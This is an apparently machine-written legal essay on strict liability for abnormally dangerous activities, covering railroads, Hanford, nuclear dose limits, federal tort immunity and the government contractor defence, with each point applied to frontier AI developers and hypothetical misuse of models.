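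*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* arose in January 1979, when a tank car at a rail yard in the Chicago suburbs began to leak acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic chemical. About 4,000 gallons escaped and some 3,000 residents had to leave the area (Sykes, 2007, *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*). The Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, which ran the yard, spent $981,022.75 on the clean-up (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 1987, *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*). It sued American Cyanamid, which had made the chemical, leased the car and filled it. The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable.

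In 1990 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit reversed that decision. Judge Richard Posner's opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, noted the usual view that a common carrier is exempt from strict liability because it cannot refuse lawful goods. But Posner did not think the shipper should be strictly liable instead. The activity in question was transporting the chemical, and the shipper had manufactured it but did not transport it. Shippers are not experts on railroads and are badly placed to choose safe routes. Sending chemicals around Chicago could mean longer journeys on worse track, which would make accidents more likely. Carelessness had caused this leak, and Posner thought negligence law could deal with that.

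Together with section 521, this means that people who live beside the track have to prove that the railroad or the shipper was careless. The railroad is exempt from strict liability because it could not refuse the cargo, and the shipper is exempt partly because it does not control the journey.

There are two reasons not to read the decision too broadly. First, Posner left open whether the shipper of something more dangerous, such as the Roseville bombs, might be strictly liable. Second, the plaintiff was a railroad in the same line of business, not one of the residents. Sykes thinks the railroad's acceptance of the risk would have been a more comfortable ground for rejecting the claim. The Restatement (Third) contains a version of that idea in section 24(a), which according to Simons removes strict liability towards people who approach a dangerous activity "for the purpose of securing some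 benefit" from it. The residents had not sought any such benefit.

### What the railroads have sought instead

In the 1970s several eastern railroads tried to avoid the duty to carry spent nuclear fuel by not publishing rates for it. The Interstate Commerce Commission ordered them to publish the rates, and two federal appeals courts supported the Commission.

Foland concluded in 2009 that railroads also had to carry toxic gases such as chlorine and ammonia, and that they would refuse this traffic if they could. The traffic came to about 100,000 carloads a year. In 2005, a collision on the Norfolk Southern railroad at Graniteville, South Carolina, released chlorine that killed nine people. Federal law still requires railroads to provide service on reasonable request.

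But that duty doesn't cover every load. The law firm Kellogg Hansen explains that since the Staggers Rail Act of 1980, a railroad can act either as a common carrier at a published rate or as a contract carrier under a private agreement. A railroad that negotiates a private contract to haul chlorine has chosen the work, so it would find section 521 harder to rely on.

Foland proposes three changes to protect the railroads:

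- Victims of a toxic gas release would have to prove negligence.
- Railroads could require shippers to cover part of the damages, perhaps in proportion to what each company earns from the shipment.
- A cap would limit the total damages from one accident.

The shipper's contribution is a form of indemnity, so it would not reduce the victims' compensation, but the negligence rule and the cap would leave some of them with less. Foland defends the cap partly because both companies would know their maximum liability in advance and could agree how to divide it.

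### Is any AI company in the railroad's position?

No American statute currently requires a company to train a frontier model or to sell access to everyone who asks. Developers choose when to release a model, set terms of use and close the accounts of customers who break them. The cloud companies that rent computers to developers also choose their customers, and websites that distribute models can remove them. If a court decided that any of this work was abnormally dangerous, neither version of the public-duty exception would normally apply. The main qualification is that the government might compel particular work through an order under the Defense Production Act.

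Most of the legal duties that developers have don't remove strict liability. A statute that requires safety tests before release doesn't require the developer to release anything. A discrimination law might stop a cloud company from rejecting a customer because of her race, but the company could still reject her because her model looked dangerous. A developer that has promised a customer two years of service has a duty to provide it, but took on that duty voluntarily.

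Most courts have required a legal duty to carry on the activity, so arguing that the economy needs AI would probably not be enough. However, the Ninth Circuit cites one decision, under Kentucky law, that applied the exception to activities of public necessity without any legal duty to perform them.

A new statute could create such a duty. Congress might decide that access to the best models is too important for a few companies to ration, and require every large developer to serve any lawful customer at a published price. Suppose a customer then uses a model to attack a hospital and causes $100 million of damage. The developer would argue that it had no choice about serving the attacker. Under section 521 it would have to persuade the court that the statute had made it a kind of common carrier, while under section 24(b) the legal obligation itself could be enough to remove strict liability.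 If the defence succeeded, the hospital would be left with a claim in negligence.

The exemption might be narrow, because a duty to serve customers is different from a duty to build the model. The railroad in Jersey City had not made the dynamite, but a developer decides what to train and how capable to make it before any customer asks for access. If the court treated training and release as the dangerous activity, the duty to serve would not remove strict liability for them. The developer would have a better argument if the statute also forced it to keep offering a model it wanted to withdraw.

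A cloud company required by statute to run any lawful model would resemble the railroad more closely. The developer would then be in the shipper's position and would probably rely on *Indiana Harbor*. But much of Posner's reasoning would not apply, because Cyanamid could not supervise the trains, while a developer that runs its model on rented computers can usually monitor how people use it, add safeguards and shut it down. The developer loses most of that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, but publishing them would be its own decision. The question Posner left open about unusually dangerous cargo would also remain.

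The attacker would also resemble a shipper, since he supplied the harmful instructions. He would be liable for a deliberate attack, but the hospital might never find him, and he would be unlikely to have $100 million. Even without a public duty, the developer could dispute strict liability because the attack was deliberate. Section 522 of the Restatement (Second), which Open Casebook reprints, preserves strict liability when a third person's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct unexpectedly causes the harm, but it does not mention deliberate wrongdoing.

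If Congress imposed a duty to serve, it could also decide who pays for accidents. It could let developers include the risk in their prices, as the Iowa judges expected railroads to do. It could also promise a publicly funded indemnity for losses too large for any company to cover.

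## Did the companies that ran the Hanford plutonium plant escape strict liability?

The companies that made plutonium for the US government at Hanford did not escape strict liability. When people who had lived downwind sued, the companies argued that they had worked under a government contract, kept their emissions within approved levels, and performed a public duty. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit rejected all three arguments. Each failed for a fairly narrow reason, though, and a company with more favourable facts might succeed.

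### The plant and the iodine

The government built Hanford in southeastern Washington during the Second World War. It lacked the expertise to run the plant, so it asked DuPont, a chemical company, to do so. DuPont refused at first, but the government persisted, and the company eventually agreed out of patriotism, for a fee of one dollar. Hanford produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

The process also released radioactive iodine (iodine-131) into the air. The iodine settled on pastures, cows ate the grass, and people drank the milk. The body concentrates iodine in the thyroid, a gland in the neck that helps control metabolism.

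The scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory who designed the process knew that this could be harmful and set "tolerance doses", including a maximum of one rad a day for the thyroid (a rad measures how much radiation the body absorbs). The main way to reduce emissions was to let the used uranium cool for longer before extracting the plutonium, because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days. The laboratory recommended 54 to 62 days, according to the District Court, E.D. Washington's ruling in *In Re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2004). In December 1944, the cooling time at one of Hanford's separation plants averaged 32.7 days. Uranium cooled for that long holds about six times as much iodine-131 as uranium cooled for 54 days.

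General Electric took over in September 1946, also for no profit. It asked for longer cooling times, and the Atomic Energy Commission refused. Most of Hanford's iodine emissions had already occurred by then. A later reconstruction placed 88% of them in the years 1944 to 1946. The public learned about the releases only in 1990, and more than 2,000 people sued.

### Six plaintiffs and two awards

Before the trial, Judge William Nielsen ruled that the work was abnormally dangerous. The companies had argued that nobody in the 1940s knew that iodine-131 caused these particular diseases. The Ninth Circuit later agreed with Nielsen that this did not matter, because the harm fell within a general field of danger that the companies should have anticipated. A developer that failed to predict exactly how its model would cause harm could expect a court to reject a similar argument.

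The companies also argued that the risk was avoidable, because longer cooling would have reduced it. Nielsen replied that wartime demand for plutonium had made longer cooling impossible in practice. He accepted that Hanford had been extremely valuable, but reasoned that the whole nation had benefited while only the people downwind bore the risk. He therefore thought the nation should compensate those who could prove they were harmed.

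That left the jury to decide only whether Hanford's radiation had caused the illnesses and how much the victims should receive. The two sides picked twelve representative plaintiffs, hoping the results would help settle the other claims. Six lost before trial, and the other six went before a jury in April 2005.

The jury awarded $227,508 to Steve Stanton and $317,251 to Gloria Wise, who both had thyroid cancer. It rejected the claims of three women with underactive thyroids and could not agree on Shannon Rhodes's claim. Rhodes, who had cancer, lost a second trial that November. The Ninth Circuit upheld the two awards but ordered new trials for the three women because of mistakes over expert evidence.

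Strict liability spared the plaintiffs from proving carelessness, but they still had to prove that they would not have fallen ill without Hanford's radiation. This was very hard because none of them had received more than 100 rads, and studies had firmly linked radiation to thyroid disease only at or above that dose. The victim of an AI-assisted attack could face a similar problem if the attacker might have succeeded without the model.

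### Why the government contract was no defence

The Ninth Circuit accepted that the government contractor defence, which depends on following federal specifications, can cover running a factory as well as designing equipment. But it held that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal statute on compensation for nuclear accidents, barred the defence at Hanford.

Congress passed the Act because companies feared that a single accident could bankrupt them. The Act combines insurance, a cap on liability and a federal indemnity. Amendments in 1988 let federal courts hear all claims over nuclear incidents, including earlier ones. Those courts apply the law of the state where the incident happened, unless that law is inconsistent with the Act's compensation provisions. For companies that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy, the government covers the liability up to the cap. According to Goetz's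 *Federal Contractor Liability*, this indemnity became mandatory in 1988.

Taxpayers, rather than DuPont or General Electric, therefore stood to pay Stanton and Wise. Addicott's *Double Indemnity for Operators of Nuclear Facilities* (1997) had already pointed out that the companies had little at stake, and argued that the contractor defence would deny compensation to people with good claims. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly. Congress wanted to attract contractors and to compensate victims, and the indemnity serves both aims. Letting companies avoid liability altogether because of the same contractor status that entitled them to an indemnity would defeat the aim of compensating victims.

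The court also relied on timing. The Ninth Circuit doubted that Congress had legislated with the modern contractor defence in mind, because the Supreme Court had defined it in June 1988, less than two months before the amendments. Goetz reasonably objects that the defence already existed in earlier cases. Some appeals courts had applied versions of it to military contractors since the 1960s. Goetz also thinks it makes little sense to hold a contractor liable when the government would have been immune if it had done the work itself. That objection is weaker, because Congress had agreed to pay for the contractor's liability through the indemnity.

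### Why the tolerance doses were no defence

The companies' argument about emissions came closer to succeeding. The Ninth Circuit accepted that strict liability cannot apply to releases within federally authorised limits, but no federal emission limits existed in the 1940s.

The companies asked the court to treat the tolerance doses as limits of that kind. Military and government scientists had recommended the doses, and the plant had adopted them under the Army's authority. But the judges described them as "site-specific safety rules" without the force of law. The district court had also said that the doses concerned how much radiation a person received, not how much the plant could release. The companies admitted scattered readings of two to two and a half times the tolerance levels.

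The companies replied that no agency could have issued binding limits so early. The Ninth Circuit thought this counted against them, because it meant they had no legal standard to rely on.

Since there was no federal limit, the court did not need to decide what would have happened if the companies had complied with one. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026), filed in a later nuclear case, describes the court's discussion of that question as dicta, remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and do not bind later courts. But other appeals courts have decided the question directly.

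### The rule on federal dose limits

After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979, more than 2,000 people brought claims that radiation had injured them. The Third Circuit held in *In Re TMI* (1995) that federal law, not state tort law, determined how much care the operators owed the public.

The federal rules of the time set fixed limits, such as 0.5 rem a year for people outside the plant (a rem is a unit of radiation's biological effect) and maximum concentrations for radioactive material leaving the site. They also required operators to keep releases "as low as is reasonably achievable". The trial judge had combined the two standards. An operator had met its duty if its releases were below a low design target, and had breached it if they were above the fixed concentration limits. Between those levels, it had met its duty only if it had used its best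 efforts.

The Third Circuit adopted only the fixed limits, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re TMI* (1995) explains. This made it much easier for operators to know what the law required, since a duty to do what is "reasonably achievable" would have brought back the arguments about reasonableness that complicated *Silkwood*. The fixed limits did not help the operators of Three Mile Island, who admitted that radiation at the site boundary had exceeded the concentration limits. The court held that they had breached their duty, but the residents still had to prove that the radiation had made them ill.

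The rule did protect the company in *O'Conner v. Commonwealth Edison Co* (ELR, 1994). A nuclear plant worker said that radiation had given him cataracts, but the dose he alleged was within the federal limits. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld judgment for the company. According to a summary by the NRC (1994), the federal nuclear regulator, the court did so because the agency's regulations override any standard of care in state tort law.

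These courts relied on preemption and did not find that compliance is generally a defence in tort. Preemption applied because Congress had given the federal government exclusive control over nuclear safety. If juries could decide how much radiation was acceptable, they would in effect be setting their own safety standards.

Under this rule, a plant is strictly liable only for harm from exposures above the limit, so the victim has to prove that hers exceeded it. Suppose the limit is 0.5 rem a year and a plant exposes a neighbour to 0.4. She recovers nothing, even if she can prove the exposure made her ill. If the plant had exposed her to 0.6 and this had made her ill, she could recover without proving that anyone was careless.

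The courts no longer agree on the rule. In the Eighth Circuit's *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corporation* (2024), two sisters alleged that radioactive waste had contaminated a creek near their homes in the St. Louis area and caused their cancers. The companies argued that only federal dose limits could determine whether they had done wrong. The court disagreed because the Price-Anderson Act applies state law unless that law is inconsistent with the Act's section on compensation, which does not mention dose limits. The court also noted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had said in 1986 that compliance with its rules did not protect a company from state tort claims.

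The Department of Justice argues that the Eighth Circuit was wrong because the 1988 amendments replaced state claims with a federal one that borrows state law only to fill gaps. *Silkwood* did not settle the question, because the evidence suggested that Kerr-McGee had not consistently followed the federal rules. But the department concedes that the statute's words could literally include state standards of care, which is a large concession because the dispute is about what Congress enacted.

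It still advised the Supreme Court to wait, and on May 18, 2026 the Court declined to hear the case, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split in Place* (2026). The law firm, which defends nuclear companies, expects plaintiffs to test the Eighth Circuit's approach elsewhere. For now, the value of staying within a federal dose limit depends on where the victim sues.

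### Patriotism is not a legal duty

The companies argued that the wartime circumstances made them comparable to public employees, whom section 521 protects. Washington's courts had never adopted that section, but the Ninth Circuit predicted that they would. The judges called the companies' public-duty argument a close question.

The judges answered that the companies had no legal obligation to run Hanford. They warned against confusing a public duty with "popular notions of patriotic duty taken at personal sacrifice". DuPont's one-dollar fee did not exempt it either. The district court noted that strict liability applies even to people who gain nothing financially from the activity.

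The district court also distinguished contractors from public servants, who have to do the work that the government assigns. An independent contractor can consider the risks first and negotiate protection, as DuPont and General Electric had done.

The companies' discretion over the work also counted against them, because the government had relied on their expertise. This reasoning fits DuPont better than General Electric, which asked for longer cooling times and had to accept the refusal. But General Electric had agreed to take over the plant, so the refusal limited how it ran the plant but did not force it to do so.

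A federal judge in Kentucky took a broader view in *Lamb v. Martin Marietta Energy Systems, Inc* (W.D. Ky. 1993). The Lamb family lived about two miles from the Paducah plant, where private companies enriched uranium for the government. Investigators found radioactive technetium on turnip greens from the family's garden, and traces of plutonium and other pollutants in a creek that crossed their land.

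The judge dismissed the family's strict-liability claim, mainly because the federal government is immune from such claims and a claim against its contractors would get around that immunity. As an alternative reason, the judge held that Kentucky law would not impose strict liability on an activity of "public necessity". Paducah was one of only two US plants that enriched uranium, for both weapons and power stations.

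Hanford was at least as important to national defence as Paducah, so importance cannot explain the different results. The Kentucky judge asked whether the country needed the work, while the Ninth Circuit asked whether the law required the companies to do it. The Ninth Circuit's question fits section 521 better. *Lamb* quotes that section but does not address whether the companies belonged to any of the groups it protects. A test based on necessity would also give victims the least protection where the activity was most valuable to everyone else.

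*Lamb* was also an easier case for the companies to win. Experts estimated that even the highest contamination measured in the creek would expose people to between 1/100 and 1/30 of the radiation that federal standards allowed, and the judge found no significant harm to the property.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A frontier developer's own safety framework resembles Hanford's tolerance doses. The framework might list the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will add if a model shows them. Following it would not defeat strict liability. Following voluntary guidance from a government testing institute would probably not defeat it either, since government scientists had helped to set the tolerance doses.

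If a statute required developers to write and follow a framework, the framework would have some legal force, but the developer would still have chosen the threshold. The Third Circuit relied on the radiation limits because they represented regulators' considered judgment about public exposure. A company's judgment about its own product is much weaker evidence that the public should accept the remaining risk.

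A binding federal threshold would be more useful to a developer. Suppose Congress gave one agency exclusive control over AI safety, and the agency set a maximum score on a test of how well a model can help someone make a pathogen. Someone then uses a model that scored below the maximum to make a pathogen. Under the approach in *O'Conner*, the developer could argue that state strict liability no longer applied. Without exclusive federal control, the threshold would look more like an ordinary safety rule, which courts usually treat as a minimum. The Eighth Circuit's approach might allow the strict liability claim even with exclusive control, depending on how Congress worded the statute.

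A regulator would also find it much harder to judge danger to the public from a model's test score than from a radiation dose. A dose limit controls how much radiation reaches people, but a test score describes only how the model performed under particular conditions, and an attacker may find a method that the testers never tried.

The comparison with Hanford is closer on national importance. An AI laboratory might accept a military project because it believes the country must not fall behind a rival. Like DuPont, it would then have a patriotic reason for the work but no legal duty to do it.

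The comparison between Hanford and AI is weakest for the contractor defence. The Ninth Circuit rejected that defence because Congress had already arranged to compensate nuclear victims and protect contractors at public expense. AI has no equivalent federal scheme. A developer that built a model to military specifications might therefore have a better chance than DuPont of avoiding liability, and the people it harmed would have no Price-Anderson indemnity to pay their claims.

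## Who can be sued when the government runs or commissions the dangerous programme?

At Hanford, a federal indemnity let victims sue the companies, with taxpayers covering any damages. Most of the government's dangerous work has no such indemnity, and the people it injures will find the federal government hard to sue. Courts cannot hold it strictly liable under its general tort statute, and often they cannot hold it liable for negligence either. Its contractors are more exposed to liability, and two Supreme Court decisions in 2026 increased that exposure. But a contractor has a good chance of escaping liability if the government ordered the very thing that caused the harm.

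### The fertiliser ships at Texas City

Because of sovereign immunity, someone hit by a careless Army driver before 1946 generally had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill for compensation. Members introduced 1,829 such bills in 1941 and 1942, and Congress approved 593, according to a footnote in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953).

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gave most of these people a right to sue. It covers injuries from the "negligent or wrongful act or omission" of a federal employee at work, if a private person would be liable under the law of the place where the act or omission occurred. Its most important exception preserves the government's immunity for a "discretionary function or duty", even if officials abuse their discretion.

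*Dalehite* tested both parts of the Act. After the Second World War, the United States had to feed occupied Germany, Japan and Korea. Shipping food was impractical, so the government made fertiliser in disused ammunition plants. Private companies, including DuPont, ran the plants to Army specifications. The fertiliser's main ingredient was ammonium nitrate, which had long been used in explosives.

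On April 16, 1947, smoke appeared in the hold of the *Grandcamp*, a French government ship at Texas City with about 1,850 tons of the fertiliser on board. The ship exploded about an hour later, and a second ship, the *High Flyer*, exploded the next day. The disaster killed 581 people, according to a History.com article quoted in US Deadly Events' *1947 — April 16-17, Grandcamp Ammonium Nitrate Explos./Fire, Texas City, TX*.

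About 300 claims followed, worth $200 million. In the test case, over the death of Henry Dalehite, the trial judge found the government careless in almost everything it had done, from adopting the export plan to failing to police the loading. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by four to three. It held that the exception covers the decision to start a programme and also the plans and specifications that officials draw up for it.

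This extended even to the temperature at which the fertiliser was bagged. In January 1947 a railroad safety bureau wrote to the Army about a boxcar fire and suggested bagging the fertiliser at a lower temperature. Officers at two of the plants advised against it because cooling would greatly raise costs or cut production. The Court treated this as a choice between safety and output that Congress had left to officials.

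The families also argued for strict liability. The Court answered briefly that the Act requires a negligent or wrongful act.

### Sonic booms over North Carolina

The U.S. Supreme Court tested that answer in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972). Military planes from California flew a training mission over North Carolina, and property owners said a sonic boom had damaged their buildings. They could not show negligence in the planning or the flying, but the federal appeals court had found that North Carolina law made anyone who caused a sonic boom strictly liable.

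The Supreme Court held by six votes to two that state law made no difference, because the United States had never consented to strict-liability claims. The owners could not avoid this bar by calling the pressure wave a trespass, as plaintiffs had done in some early blasting cases.

Justice Stewart dissented because he thought "wrongful" covered everything that state law treats as a tort, including activities subject to strict liability. The drafting history gives him some support, since a House committee had added the word to reach acts that were "wrongful but not necessarily negligent". The majority replied that Congress had studied the Texas City disaster after *Dalehite* and had not overturned the Court's reading of the Act.

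If a state legislature declared frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, victims could use the statute against a private developer, but *Laird* would prevent them from using it against a federal agency that trained the same model itself.

### Fallout from Nevada

Proof of carelessness is often not enough either. Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission set off more than 100 atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued over some 500 deaths and injuries. The trial judge heard 24 representative claims and found the government liable on nine.

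The evidence of carelessness was substantial. The Commission had monitored downwind towns at random instead of checking each person's exposure, and it had decided against testing milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern". The Tenth Circuit nevertheless reversed all nine awards in *Allen v. United States* (1987). Congress had told the Commission to protect health but let it decide how. The judges accepted that the government could probably have made better plans, but the exception protects bad plans too. The victims had not identified any case in which staff ignored a specific instruction.

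Judge McKay agreed only because he thought the Supreme Court had left him no choice. He wrote that two hundred years after Americans rejected George III, the rule that "the king can do no wrong" still applied to all but trivial matters. He thought the Act was largely a false promise except in cases of "fender benders" and perhaps some medical malpractice.

This rule gives an agency more protection when its safety duties are vague. A year after *Allen*, in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a claim by the family of a baby who had caught polio from an oral vaccine. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. Officials have no discretion to skip a mandatory step. So a statute that tells a federal AI laboratory to "protect the public" gives a victim little basis for a claim. But if a rule requires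 staff to disconnect a hacking model from the internet before every test, the victim can sue in negligence if staff forget.

### What Congress paid instead

Congress can still compensate people whose claims the courts reject. It accepted "compassionate responsibility" for the Texas City disaster in *Public Law 378* (August 1955). Victims had to prove only that the disaster had caused their losses. But no claim could exceed $25,000, the government deducted most insurance payments from the award, and with few exceptions only people who had sued by April 1950 could apply. More than eight years after the explosions, 1,394 victims received $17 million, or about $12,000 each on average.

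People exposed to fallout waited longer for compensation. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 gives one-time payments to people with listed diseases who lived in listed areas during the tests. They do not have to prove what made them ill, which was the hardest part of the Hanford claims. The scheme has awarded more than $3.3 billion, including payments to uranium workers and others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026).

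A law passed in July 2025 revived and widened the scheme, and raised the payment for people downwind from $50,000 to $100,000. By January 6, 2026, the government had approved 455 of their claims under the new law, and 1,894 more were pending (Department of Justice, *Awards to Date*, 2026). Cost had been a serious obstacle. Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) reports that the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that an earlier version would cost $147.1 billion over ten years.

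Like strict liability, these schemes compensate people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. In other respects they are a poor substitute, because the amounts are fixed and payment depends on whether victims can win support in Congress. They also do little to encourage caution, because the officials who plan a dangerous programme have usually left long before the government pays.

### Dikes on the Missouri

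A private company that works for the government doesn't share the government's immunity, but it may have a defence if it followed the government's instructions. The oldest version of this defence comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The government hired a company to redirect the Missouri River, and, as expected, the company's dikes caused the river to wash away almost 100 acres of the Yearsley family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the government could lawfully authorise the work and the company had stayed within its instructions. The family could still seek compensation from the government for the lost land.

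Contractors often called this protection "derivative sovereign immunity". The Supreme Court rejected that description in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (February 25, 2026, available on FindLaw). GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado under a federal contract. Detainees sued over two of its policies. One made them clean common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and the other paid them $1 a day for other work. The trial judge found that the contract did not require GEO to adopt either policy. GEO wanted to appeal immediately, as a defendant claiming true immunity usually can.

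All nine justices agreed that the contractor had to wait until the trial court had finished before appealing. Justice Kagan explained that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defence to liability, and that the government's immunity does not pass to those who act on its behalf. That reasoning also undermines the Kentucky decision on the Paducah uranium plant, which relied mainly on the government's immunity.

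The delay means that a contractor may now have to hand over documents and go through a trial before a higher court considers its defence. Sacilotto, Walsh and Obermeier (2026), in *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*, expect the decision to change how contractors budget for lawsuits and price their work. The decision could help victims of an AI accident even more than it helps detainees, because the company that made a model holds so much of the evidence about it.

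### The helicopter hatch and the suicide bomber

The government contractor defence took its modern form in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed during training. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. Nobody could sue the government for choosing that design, because of the discretionary-function exception. The Supreme Court did not want state law to penalise the same choice through a claim against the manufacturer. It held that federal law displaces a design claim if:

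1. the United States approved precise specifications for the equipment
2. the equipment conformed to them
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers in the specifications that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court gave two examples of claims that would normally survive. In the first, the government bought a stock helicopter without specifying the disputed feature. In the second, the contract fixed an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its construction, so the manufacturer could meet the contract and still add a safety feature that state law required.

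Some lower courts then gave military contractors much broader protection in war zones. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that broader protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided on April 22, 2026. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, worked for a Fluor subcontractor in a vehicle yard at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army required contractors to hire Afghans where possible, and had approved Nayeb despite knowing about his past Taliban links. Fluor was supposed to escort him whenever he left his work site. On the day of the attack he walked around the base for nearly an hour, wearing a bomb he had built with tools he did not need for his job. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted him before he could reach a larger crowd. The explosion killed five people and permanently disabled Hencely.

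The Army blamed Fluor's lax supervision, but the appeals court held that federal law barred Hencely's negligence claim because Fluor was supporting combat operations under military command. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Thomas compared Fluor's contract to the one for the air conditioner, because the Army had asked Fluor to hire Afghans and run services on the base but had neither ordered nor authorised it to leave Nayeb unsupervised.

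Justice Alito warned in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, so a jury might have to judge the decision to let Nayeb onto the base. That risk also exists in ordinary cases where a contractor blames its customer. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) describes the new approach as an inquiry into specific conduct instead of a rule for the whole battlefield. Contractors are likely to reconsider their prices as a result, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026).

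### Do government orders answer a strict-liability claim?

*Hencely* is most useful to victims who can prove negligence. Hencely could point to an instruction that Fluor had ignored. A strict-liability claimant alleges no misconduct that a court could compare with the contract. The claim is based on the dangerous activity itself, which the government requested.

A contractor could therefore argue that *Yearsley* protects it from strict liability as long as it followed orders. The victim's best reply is that the government ordered the activity but not the accident, whereas the loss of the Yearsleys' land was the expected result of the dikes. The Court in *Hencely* described *Yearsley* as covering a contractor sued "precisely for accomplishing what the Federal Government requested", and that description doesn't fit an explosion or an escaped model very well.

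The victim could also argue that strict liability leaves the company free to carry on the work, as Justice Blackmun argued about compensation in *Silkwood*. But the Court in *Boyle* worried that contractors would pass the cost of judgments on to the government. The California decision against Lockheed over its rocket test supports the victim, but it came before *Boyle*, and neither of the 2026 decisions concerned strict liability. The victim seems to have the better argument where the harm was an accident, but *Boyle* is a serious obstacle where the government knowingly chose the design that caused the harm.

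### Immunity by order: the weedkiller case

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Section 707 protects a company from damages for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. *Yearsley* does not protect a company that followed an invalid order, because its defence requires valid authority.

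Section 707 clearly applies to contract disputes. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that it could excuse a manufacturer that had delivered airliners late because military orders came first. Its effect on injury claims is much less clear. Companies made Agent Orange, the defoliant used in Vietnam, under compulsory government orders. Two of them settled with veterans who blamed it for their illnesses, then asked the government to reimburse them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused, noting that section 707 provides immunity from liability but no right to reimbursement.

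On February 18, 2026, President Trump used the Defense Production Act to support American production of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. Bayer's Monsanto, which makes Roundup, already faced many lawsuits from people with cancer. The White House order, *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus*, "confers all immunity provided for in section 707" and requires producers to comply with it. It also directs the agriculture secretary not to issue orders that would put a producer's "corporate viability" at risk.

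The consumer-law site Drugwatch's *Will Trump's Glyphosate Order Shield Roundup* (2026) concludes that whether the order protects Roundup depends on how judges read the statute. Section 707 does not expressly exclude dangerous products, although Congress did not write it as a broad shield for them. Gremillion's *The Round-Up Executive Order* (2026) attacks the immunity clause as an apparent betrayal of health campaigners who had supported the administration.

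The clause may protect producers less than it appears to. An executive order can't enlarge the immunity that Congress enacted, so a producer must still show that the harm resulted from compliance. Anyone who fell ill from spraying Roundup before February 2026 was not injured by compliance with this order. Later users are a harder case because "indirectly" is broad. But Monsanto was selling the product anyway, and an order to keep making a weedkiller doesn't require it to leave a cancer warning off the bottle. The viability clause adds little, since it restricts the secretary's orders and doesn't mention damages awards.

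### Protection by agreement

The government can also promise to cover a contractor's losses. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, gives the President unusual freedom over defence contracts. Agencies have used it to indemnify contractors, including the maker of the military's anthrax vaccine, against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks". The contract defines the risk, and the government pays for the resulting losses that insurance does not cover. The indemnity normally excludes losses caused by the wilful misconduct or bad faith of the contractor's senior managers.

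Suppose a developer builds a hacking model for the military under such an indemnity agreement, and the model causes a hospital $100 million of damage. If the developer's insurance covers $20 million of that, the government pays the other $80 million. Under section 707, by contrast, the hospital might recover nothing. Defence contractors have relied on old indemnities to recover the cost of cleaning up pollution under CERCLA.

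Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, when companies feared that a single failure of a security product could ruin them. The Department of Homeland Security can designate a product or service as an anti-terrorism technology. If someone then sues the seller over an act of terrorism, the claim goes to federal court and punitive damages are unavailable. The seller's liability cannot exceed the insurance that the department required, so victims bear any loss above that amount.

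The department can go further and certify the technology, which creates a presumption that the seller has the government contractor defence. A victim can overcome the presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in submitting information to the department. The presumption applies even if the seller has no government customer. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, MGM, which owned the hotel and the concert site, argued that the Act barred victims' claims because its security contractor held a certification. MGM settled before any court decided the point.

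An AI system that screens airport baggage or detects cyberattacks could fit this scheme. A general-purpose model would not fit easily, because the technology must be for preventing terrorism or limiting its effects. A developer could not easily use the Act to protect itself from liability if a terrorist misused an ordinary chatbot.

### Buying a model and commissioning one

A military contract alone gives a frontier developer little protection. In each arrangement below, a model used for the government damages a hospital, and the hospital sues in a state that applies strict liability to frontier AI. No court has yet decided such a case.

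| Arrangement | Comparable example | Likely effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| An agency buys access to the developer's ordinary commercial model. | *Boyle*'s stock helicopter | The claim probably survives. |
| A contract asks for a model that finds flaws in enemy networks but leaves the training to the developer. | The air conditioner | The claim probably survives. |
| The government is told of the danger but requires the developer to remove a particular safeguard, and the removal causes the harm. | The helicopter hatch | *Boyle* may defeat the claim. |
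| The developer runs the model for the military and ignores an instruction to keep it off public networks. | Fluor's failure to supervise Nayeb | The claim probably survives, and the hospital may also prove negligence. |

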